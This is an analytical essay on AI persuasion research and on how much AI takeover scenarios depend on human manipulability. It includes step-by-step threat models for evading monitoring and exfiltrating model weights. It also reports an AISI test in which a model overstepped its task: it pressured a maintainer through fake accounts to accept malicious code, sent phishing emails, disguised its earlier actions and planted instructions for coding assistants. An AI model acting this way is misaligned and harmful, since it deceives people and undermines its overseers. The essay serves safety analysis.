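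Most of the effect on opinion fades. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* answered a follow-up, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1, and those who had talked to the AI did not give measurably more of it than the others. If an AI needs only one irreversible act, the effect would fade too late to matter.

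### What makes an AI more persuasive

A forecast of future persuasion depends on where improvements come from. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models ranged from ones small enough for a laptop to the largest available in May 2025. Persuasiveness rose with the amount of computing power used to train a model:

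expected gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new training compute ÷ old training compute)

Ten times the computing power adds about 1.6 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13) to the average shift in opinion, and a hundred times adds about 3.2. When the researchers gave models of different sizes identical training in conversation, the gain from a tenfold increase was 1.83 points, which suggests that size itself helps. Among models that companies had given their own final training, the gain was only 0.32 points and could have been zero.

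Post-training, the finishing stage of a model's development, can affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations with measured results to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to open models on average and raised a small one from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

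So a group without much computing power could build a fairly persuasive AI. But the method depends on thousands of measured outcomes, and an AI trying to get an engineer to disable a monitor would have no such record to learn from. It could practise on simulated engineers, but how much that helped would depend on how closely they resembled real ones. The digital twins that Peng and Toubia's team tested did not closely resemble the people they simulated.

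Instructions also affected how persuasive models were. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some sophisticated psychological approaches, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The Star reports that the share of accurate claims from one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to flood people with information.

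Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and in some versions also their age, politics and other basic facts. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than one point in any version. The result is good evidence that a short profile does little to help an AI persuade individual voters, but much weaker evidence about an AI that knows which colleague an engineer resents because it has read her messages for a year.

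Past trends show no sign of a sudden jump to superhuman persuasion, meaning influence clearly better than the best human persuaders' on several important dimensions. If the trend continued, a thousandfold increase in training compute would add less than five points. However, the trend covers only the effect of one short conversation about politics, and a person can read only so much text in ten minutes. An AI that became much better at choosing whom to approach, or when, might gain little on this test and still become far more dangerous.

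### When the AI is trying to mislead

The political experiments mixed rational persuasion with manipulation, because the AI often made false claims and hid its purpose. Two other studies had an AI steer people towards an answer or choice that was bad for them.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid participants to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people more often than humans with a financial incentive to succeed, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered participants' accuracy. Its influence weakened over repeated exchanges, while the human persuaders' influence did not. This is weak evidence against the assumption that people always become easier to sway as an AI gets to know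 them, since a series of quiz questions is a poor model of a working relationship.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to relying on an AI adviser. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AIs and rated them again. The first AI tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

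In the financial decisions, people who talked to either manipulative AI switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time. The rate with the helpful AI was 35.8% according to the paper's abstract but 28.3% according to its results section. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative AIs and 12.8% with the helpful one. People switched to harmful options about as often with an ordinary chatbot that had a hidden aim as with one that was also given psychological tactics.

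These effects are far larger than those in the political experiments, but the two are hard to compare. Participants had nothing at stake and no independent way to check a product. The study also had no group that decided without an AI, so the gap between the conditions includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. An AI can probably steer people much more easily when they have come to it for help and have no strong opinion. Many decisions inside a company, such as which software package to install, are like that.

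Most participants did not seem to realise that the AI was manipulating them. At least three-quarters of those who had talked to a manipulative AI called it helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% when the AI also used psychological tactics. Those tactics may have made the AI easier to detect without making it more effective.

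In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to influence people, but an AI may also try to do so without instructions. AISI describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what its testers had authorised and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The model used persuasion as one step in a technical attack, and persuasion would probably play the same role in many hard-power scenarios.

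### Which kinds of manipulability this evidence covers

The experiments measure the average change in opinion after a short conversation very well, and actions that require little of people reasonably well. They show much less about how the changes are distributed. In the debate experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. These percentages don't show how far people moved, because someone near the middle of the scale can change sides with only a small change in opinion.

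The averages also wouldn't reveal a few extremely susceptible people. If one participant in 200 moved the full 100 points and nobody else moved, the average would rise by half a point, which is smaller than the margin of error in any row of the table above. AI beat humans in almost every group the researchers examined, such as those based on age, politics or personality, but a rare, extremely susceptible person would be just as hard to detect in a group average.

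Experiments have barely tested whether AI can persuade people to take serious personal risks. The clicking task gives a little reason to doubt that people who will sign their name will also make sacrifices. But many of Milgram's volunteers gave what they believed were severe electric shocks at the request of a stranger they had met less than an hour before, so a weak result on a tedious task cannot show that people would refuse a serious request.

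The main comparisons also don't cover long relationships, since the persuaders and participants were strangers and most conversations ended within 15 minutes. AISI has studied relationships separately. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) treats an AI's tendency to seek a relationship as a distinct capability alongside persuasion and deception. She reports that people came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and that a moderately relationship-seeking AI created the strongest attachment. Researchers have yet to measure how often wanting to talk to an AI leads to being willing to break rules for it.

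## Why is there little sign of AI persuasion outside the laboratory?

If AI can out-argue champion debaters, campaigns and propagandists should be winning with it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs of this in the 2026 US midterm elections and on social media, and found almost none. Republicans spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements and lost badly, hardly any voters answered campaign chatbots, and covert influence operations using ChatGPT reached almost nobody. Tadepalli concludes that the persuasion seen in studies does not carry over to the real world. His figures mostly hold up, but they are stronger evidence that voters are hard to reach than that voters are hard to persuade once reached.

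### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli puts spending on AI-generated ads at $187 million or more and attributes about 90% of it to Republicans. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the same total, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle, but applies the 90% to the number of ads rather than the money spent. All ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ads made up less than 3% of it.

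The true figure for AI ads is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified such ads through news reports, disclaimers and AI visuals. These methods would miss an ad that combined real footage with a script written by a chatbot.

Most of these ads were also unlike the chatbots in the experiments, which persuaded people by answering them at length with facts. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. In the best-known example, a fake version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, wore a dress and sang a parody of a show tune. After Talarico won, Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway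 voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Even a good advertisement is at a disadvantage because it can't reply. In a large experiment cited by Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, a conversation was 41 to 52% more effective than a single static message.

Tadepalli considers the polls his most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found a similar average error of 3.5 points, compared with a typical error of 2.8 points since 1998.

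However, Morris traces most of that error to the way pollsters guessed who would vote. In his own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. The 2024 votes they recalled also matched those of the people who turned out in 2026. The polls had reached the right people, but the models used to identify likely voters relied too much on who had voted before. An error with that cause is not evidence for or against persuasion.

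A poll miss also can't reveal any persuasion that happened before the last interviews, because the final polls would already include its effect. The Wesleyan researchers had already counted almost $80 million of AI advertising by early September. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without those ads.

A rough calculation shows that the effect would be hard to see. Simon quotes an estimate that traditional campaign methods cost about $100 per persuaded voter. At that price, 90% of $187 million would win about 1.7 million votes, or 1.5% of an electorate of 110 million, roughly the turnout in recent midterms. If all those voters switched from Democrats to Republicans, the margin would move by three points, about as much as the polls' usual error. The field experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled suggest that the real effect of ordinary campaigning is much closer to zero. So the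 AI ads could have worked as well as any others without a visible effect.

Distrust of AI may have weakened some of the ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which AI disclaimers made voters significantly more distrustful of both real and fake videos. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer, so the labels can't explain much of the ads' failure. Viewers may have recognised some of the fakes without a label.

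### Chatbots that text voters

Campaign chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested, because voters can argue with them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that give language models approved material and have them text voters, mostly to find out what people care about and sometimes to change their minds. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

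Other campaigns had similar results. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A partner in a texting firm gave a higher rate, 5 to 10%, in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But he also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation for every hundred texts. (Some people will have received several.)

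These reply rates show very little about how persuasive the AI is. A Republican strategist told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers. Most people who ignored the campaign had therefore never heard from the AI. They had ignored an unsolicited political text, and one Ohio voter was getting up to five of those a day.

The low reply rate would hide even a very strong effect:

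average effect on everyone texted = share who have a conversation × effect on those who do

Suppose a conversation with a campaign chatbot moved opinion by 13 points, as in the laboratory. If all of the 1.7% who replied had a full conversation, the average shift across everyone texted would be 0.22 points. If only the 10 to 20% of them who stayed for an hour did, it would be between 0.02 and 0.04 points. No election result could reveal an effect that small, so we can't use results to judge whether a chatbot is persuasive. Taylor's easy win is as weak as evidence for chatbots as the Republicans' defeat is as evidence against AI ads.

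### Covert influence operations

Governments that run propaganda campaigns have fewer scruples than American candidates, so Tadepalli also looked at OpenAI's reports on foreign operations that used ChatGPT. The first report, in 2024, rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. None scored above 2, meaning that none gained a real following. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

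This fits the rest of Tadepalli's case, but the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. OpenAI also sees only the operations it catches using its products, and a careful operator could run an open model on private computers. Tadepalli adds that the bot accounts he notices online are unconvincing, including hundreds that campaigned against limits on chip exports to China. This is weak evidence, because nobody would notice the convincing ones.

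### Attention is the hard part

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easy but getting someone's attention is difficult. He expects this to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill. He quotes an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This supports his view, since AI lowers the total cost by only a quarter to a half even though it can write the messages for almost nothing.

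Tadepalli's explanation is similar. People in experiments have agreed to give the AI their attention. They let it write long, detailed messages and treat it as a trustworthy source by default. A canvasser, by contrast, has to interest people before they close the door. He also suspects that people who volunteer for such studies don't hold their views very strongly, but that is a guess, since many of them sign up for the money.

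Linch concludes that AI is more persuasive than professionals in the laboratory but probably not in the real world. Linch places current AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median human and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. This estimate, which Linch holds with moderate uncertainty, relies more on the apparent lack of real-world effects than on the experiments. It also averages over many different skills, including building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and inventing ideologies. An AI could be poor at most of these and still be excellent at a long typed argument with someone already listening.

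### Cases where AI did change what people believed or did

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran AI accounts there using GPT-4o, then dropped the study after a public backlash. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. GPT-4o had reached about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where contractors rated similar written arguments.

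The AI lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch argues that this makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI trying to take over would not follow research ethics either. The experiment is good evidence that AI can change the minds of real people who don't know they are in a study. But these people had asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention, and its rank among forum users doesn't show how often it changed someone's mind. The experiment supports both Simon's view of the bottleneck and Linch's concern about deception.

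Fraudsters can get attention by impersonating someone the target has to answer. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee sent the criminals about $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

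The fraud needed one person to take a few irreversible actions, like the laboratory story in which an AI talks researchers into letting it copy its own weights. It also surrounded a doubtful person with fake colleagues who had no doubts, the reverse of the dissent that weakened conformity in Asch's experiments. But human criminals planned it and used AI for the faces and voices. Fraudsters were already impersonating executives by email, so the case mainly shows that AI can defeat a check people used to rely on, seeing and hearing their colleagues.

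Long conversations with chatbots have left some people with delusions, even though nobody had told the chatbots to mislead them. In August 2025 The New York Times described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who talked with ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption, and wrote to government agencies to warn them. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it assured him that it was. He began to recover after describing the idea to a different chatbot.

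The best-known prevalence figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not measure how many people became ill because of a chatbot. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so many of the 560,000 would probably have had symptoms anyway. OpenAI would also have missed people who showed no signs in their messages.

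If a company's 5,000 employees resembled ChatGPT's users, 0.07% would be three or four people in any given week. Few of them would have access to anything dangerous, and a deluded person is hard to steer. Brooks drew attention to himself by writing to the authorities, which a scheming AI would not want an accomplice to do. Cases like his are evidence that a few weeks of intensive contact can affect some people far more than a survey average suggests, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could choose what those people do.

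### Reaching an electorate and reaching an insider

Reach matters so much that the same persuasive skill can be nearly useless in one setting and dangerous in another. In the earlier example of 200 employees who could each open the door, a 1% chance of each giving way meant an 87% chance that at least one would. That assumes they all pay attention to the AI. If the AI has to send them unsolicited texts and only 1.7% reply, that chance falls to about 3%:

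1 − (1 − 0.017 × 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

The AI is equally persuasive in both cases. The midterm evidence should therefore make planners less worried about an AI that tries to win over an electorate from outside, at least while people keep ignoring political messages. It should hardly change their view of an AI that tries to turn an insider, because the campaigns would have disappointed whether or not AI could persuade insiders.

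An AI trying to influence an election might do better by slanting the summaries that a few hundred political consultants rely on than by texting a million voters. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57% of respondents used AI every day, mostly for internal work such as drafting proposals and summarising research.

Daily use solves only the problem of getting attention. An engineer can check much of an AI's work, may know how such systems fail, and has colleagues who will ask why she switched off a monitor. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had people's regular attention for eight weeks and still barely changed their opinions. If a planner replaced the 1% in the example with 0.01%, the chance of at least one employee giving way would be 2%, even if the AI reached every employee. The planner can't use the midterms to choose between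 those numbers.

The bottleneck also applies mainly to outsiders. No campaign in 2026 could make ChatGPT argue for its candidate whenever someone asked about taxes, so campaigns had to buy attention that the most popular assistants already had. A misaligned AI running inside such an assistant would start with hundreds of millions of users who came to it for help. But to shift an election, it would have to slant many answers in the same direction, and anyone could look for the pattern by asking it the same questions.

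## How much does each scenario depend on people being manipulable?

If people were half as easy to manipulate as expected, some takeover plans would become nearly hopeless, while others would be about as likely to succeed as before. The effect on a plan depends on how many of its steps rely on the AI deceiving or persuading someone, and whether the AI has another way to do them.

### Two plans, step by step

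The table takes apart the laboratory story from Dassanayake and colleagues and the hard-power story from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

| Story | Step | People must be | Another way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Earn the researchers' trust | deceived about the AI's aims | none |
| Laboratory | Get wider access to company systems | persuaded | hack in |
| Laboratory | Get the monitoring switched off | persuaded | evade or disable it |
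| Laboratory | Gather supporters among the staff | persuaded | none, though a hacker wouldn't need them |
| Laboratory | Get permission to handle its own weights | deceived about the purpose | steal them |
| Laboratory | Copy the weights to an outside server | absent | none needed |
| Hard-power | Get companies to run huge numbers of AIs | deceived about the AIs' aims | none |
| Hard-power | Take over the servers | absent | trick an employee into revealing a password |
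| Hard-power | Hide this behind fake work | deceived | use machines that nobody checks |
| Hard-power | Buy property and computers | paid | steal computing power |
| Hard-power | Build weapons | paid | use robots |
| Hard-power | Disable or seize people's equipment | absent | trick the people who run it |

If an AI had to use the alternatives to manipulation at every step of the laboratory story, it would be carrying out a hard-power plan. In Karnofsky's story, tricking an employee helps when the AI can't find a software flaw, but most steps only require people to work for pay or look the other way.

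In both scenarios, the AI first deceives people by behaving well while they test it, so they conclude that it is safe. This depends little on anyone's psychology, because a careful examiner who sees only good behaviour will reach the same conclusion as a gullible one. Neither plan therefore fails at this step merely because people are hard to manipulate.

The laboratory story also ends well before takeover. Once the AI has a copy of itself on an outside server, it still has to gain decisive control, either by persuading many more people or by going through most of Karnofsky's steps. In the second case, the persuasion in the laboratory would be only the first step of a hard-power plan.

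### Paying people and manipulating them

A builder who puts up a warehouse for a client he doesn't know does it for the money. If the client is an AI, it doesn't have to change his mind about anything, because builders rarely ask what a warehouse is for. It needs funds and a plausible legal identity to hire him, so this would work almost as well if people couldn't be persuaded of anything.

This scenario also involves some deception, since the builder would presumably refuse if he knew his client was an AI preparing to seize power. But leaving out a fact that nobody asks about takes much less skill than overcoming someone's objections. A more sceptical builder might help a little to prevent the takeover, but a bank that checked who really owned the client's account would help much more.

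Bribery falls in between. Dassanayake and colleagues class it as manipulation, although a bribed engineer may understand exactly what she is doing. People whom no argument could persuade may still take a bribe from an AI that has made a lot of money. Studies of how well people resist arguments would not show who can be bribed. But each person the AI pays to do something suspicious might report it.

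### Could an AI win without being unusually persuasive?

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with human-like skills would be a "civilization-level problem" if they sought to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people. None of them would have to be a genius or unusually persuasive. People with ordinary powers of persuasion already run companies, armies and criminal gangs, and hundreds of millions of AIs with the same powers could divide up the tasks and work day and night.

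The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith allows for the same possibility in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. A system that was superb at research and engineering but poor at persuasion could still qualify.

This argument establishes that exceptional persuasion is unnecessary in principle. It doesn't establish that a hard-power takeover would be easy, and there are serious practical objections:

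- The AIs run on chips in data centres that people own, power and repair. An AI that disabled its opponents too early would also lose the workers who keep it running.
- Weapons take materials, testing and factory time. Faster thinking shortens the design work but doesn't make concrete set or cells grow any sooner.
- A huge population of AIs would have to coordinate without anyone noticing, and one clumsy copy could give the rest away.
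- Defenders will have AIs too, some of them assigned to watch the others.

The first objection means that the hard-power plan depends on people more than the table suggests. The AI would need human workers for years, until robots can run power stations and chip factories, and it would have to pay, threaten or mislead them. But it would depend mostly on their willingness to keep doing their normal jobs. Most of the objections weaken as AIs get better at hacking and physical work, so they are stronger against a takeover next year than against one in 20 years.

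### Hacking and robotics in late 2026

AI has quickly become better at hacking. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder test network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not expect the same help. A misaligned AI inside a laboratory might not have those safeguards either.

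Criminals are already using weaker tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The tools search exhaustively, learn from failure and cost little to run, but they exploit no new kinds of weakness. They also create a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

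This is reassuring about criminals who rely on cheap open models, but less so about the strongest AIs. A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). An AI that can find a way in through a vulnerability nobody planted has less need to trick an employee.

Robotics is further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only its notes and code from practice. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in an evaluation company's index, ahead of any system designed to control robots.

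Progress has also sped up. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could do at least four times in five rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November. The rise from 17% to 25% had taken the whole previous year. But Playground notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved. For now, an AI that wanted a building put up or a machine repaired would have to get people to do it.

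### The July 2026 test

The clearest example of a plan that mixed hacking with manipulation comes from an AISI test in July 2026. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. It had left the internet connected so that the models could download tools, and had switched off their cyber safeguards. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the challenge and targeted real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

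In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, then made several fake accounts to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent phishing emails to real developers, according to The Record. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish the challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to conclude that there was no legitimate solution.

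The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, not because of a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

By the rough test from earlier, part of this plan could still work without persuasion. The malicious code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval, so that route depended completely on manipulating a person. But the model also tried other routes, such as planting hidden instructions for AI coding assistants to carry out. An assistant that obeys them could do the damage even if its owner is very hard to fool.

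One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence about how manipulable people are. The fake accounts were pressing a stranger who had good reason to inspect the code, which is different from asking a colleague for a favour after a year of useful work. The test is better evidence that an AI may start manipulating people when they block a technical goal. Anthropic describes another such case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib to make him reverse his decision to reject its code.

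The test also bears on the objection that AIs would struggle to coordinate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, but they did so in plain view, which falls far short of conspiring in secret.

AISI's researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common this behaviour is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model's reasoning usually included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

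When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers. In one run it couldn't get an email account or get past a captcha. So it sometimes failed before anyone could resist it. Newer Anthropic models attacked rarely or never, and their stated reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But they also suspected much more often that researchers were testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much the models have really improved.

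### How the risk changes with manipulability

A rough model shows how differently the two kinds of plan respond. Let *m* be the chance that the AI succeeds in manipulating a person it needs. Suppose that a persuasion-led plan must win over three people separately, with no way round any of them:

chance of success = *m* × *m* × *m* = *m*³

A hard-power plan has to get into a protected network. Hacking alone works with chance *t*, and if it fails, the AI tries to trick an employee. All the other steps together work with chance *h*:

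chance of success = *h* × [*t* + (1 − *t*) × *m*]

The following table uses invented values of 50% for *t* and 10% for *h*. The last column assumes that AIs try the two plans equally often.

| Chance of manipulating each person | Persuasion-led plan succeeds | Hard-power plan succeeds | Hard-power share of successful takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51.2% | 9.0% | 15% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 7.0% | 52% |
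| 20% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 98% |
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Halving manipulability from 80% to 40% cuts the persuasion-led plan's chance of success to an eighth of what it was, but reduces the hard-power plan's chance by less than a quarter. Low manipulability therefore lowers the total risk and makes hard power a larger share of what remains. It can't bring the total to zero, because the AI can still gain access by hacking.

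An AI that can choose its plan will also switch plans depending on *m*. With these numbers, it does better with persuasion when *m* is above about 41% and with hard power when *m* is below that. Making people more resistant to manipulation helps a great deal until the AI switches to hard power, and much less after that.

That switching point depends heavily on how many people the AI has to win over. The model treats the three people as independent. If whatever convinces one of them always convinces the others, the plan's chance of success is *m* instead of *m*³, and persuasion becomes the better choice once *m* passes about 5%. If any one of 200 employees can open the door alone, as in the earlier example, the switching point falls to about 0.03%, or one person in 4,000. Someone judging which scenario is more likely may therefore learn more from a company's rules about who can approve what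 than from another persuasion experiment.

The model also oversimplifies by using the same *m* for both plans. A phishing email works if one hurried person clicks a link, whereas the laboratory story requires people to break their employer's rules after months of contact. Engineers might be nearly impossible to persuade and still click on bad links. In that case the persuasion-led plan would fail, and the hard-power plan would keep most of the help it gets from human error.

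Better hacking makes human resistance to manipulation matter less. If *t* rises from 50% to 90%, the hard-power plan succeeds 9% of the time even when nobody can be manipulated, and 10% of the time when everybody can. Results on AISI's test networks suggest that *t* is rising quickly, at least for networks like those. The value of *h* is much harder to estimate because it includes the money, factories and years of physical work, and no test has yet covered all of those together.

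## How do researchers and institutions weigh the two today?

Researchers who have seen much the same evidence rank persuasion very differently, and so do AI companies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks most closely. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

### Putting persuasion near the top

Many people in AI safety treat persuasion as one of many capabilities to monitor. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, ranks it among the most important. Linch thinks AIs could well become more persuasive than the best humans soon, and that superhuman persuasion would be a key capability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to takeover.

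Linch imagines such an AI as substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, but it wouldn't need to be impossible to resist. Linch also counts changing what people expect others to do as persuasion. For example, a general who wrongly believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it, and if enough generals believe this, it becomes true. None of them has to change his mind about whether a coup is a good idea. The experiments with debaters and canvassers didn't test this kind of persuasion.

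Linch adds that persuasion could do great damage even without a takeover. It could leave people with false beliefs just when they have to decide how to handle superhuman AI, or entrench preferences they would have given up after more thought.

Linch has since moderated the ranking. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards giving a pause in AI development higher priority. The order matters because persuasion is most useful to an AI that still depends on people, and AIs that could do research by themselves might soon get better at hacking, robotics and whatever else a hard-power takeover requires. In a 2023 post that Tadepalli reproduces, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,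 predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI may not have to beat the best human persuaders by much, because it could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into whichever of them made progress. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of major states without superhuman help. Each needed some luck, but an AI with many candidates and years to wait for a crisis would need less. A dictator under its influence could order people to build whatever the AI wanted, and AI surveillance would make disobedience easier to catch.

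Suppose an AI backs 50 such people and each has an independent 3% chance of taking over a state. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. But if each also has an independent 3% chance of exposing the AI, the chance of exposure is also about 78%. The AI could lower that risk by hiding its aims from the people it backed, but it would then have less control over what they did in power. The historical examples also include only people who succeeded. Hardly anyone has seized power repeatedly in different countries, so it is hard to tell exceptional skill from being the right person at the right moment.

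Persuasion doesn't have to involve deception, either. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them true evidence of it. A persuader who finds an action that benefits both sides can profit from honest advice, much as a trader profits by bringing buyers and sellers together. Binder expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to be superhuman at this, which sets a minimum for how persuasive they could be. Teaching people to spot lies would not protect them from this kind of persuasion, because it doesn't rely on lies. For example, an official who lets an AI run the tax office may get the savings it promised, even if the AI wants the job for other reasons.

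Some researchers want to protect people's control over their own beliefs and actions more generally, which they call "cognitive security". *AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a position paper, describes the research as fragmented and proposes a common set of threat models, defences and measurements. Supporters note that governments, advertisers and AI developers all have reasons to exploit psychological weaknesses, so the danger doesn't depend on AI having aims of its own. They also see potential political allies in child-safety campaigners, who helped block a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the US and might support independent testing of chatbots' effects on people. Such tests would probably detect harm to ordinary users much more easily than an AI's attempt to manipulate one engineer into helping it.

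### The adviser who is usually right

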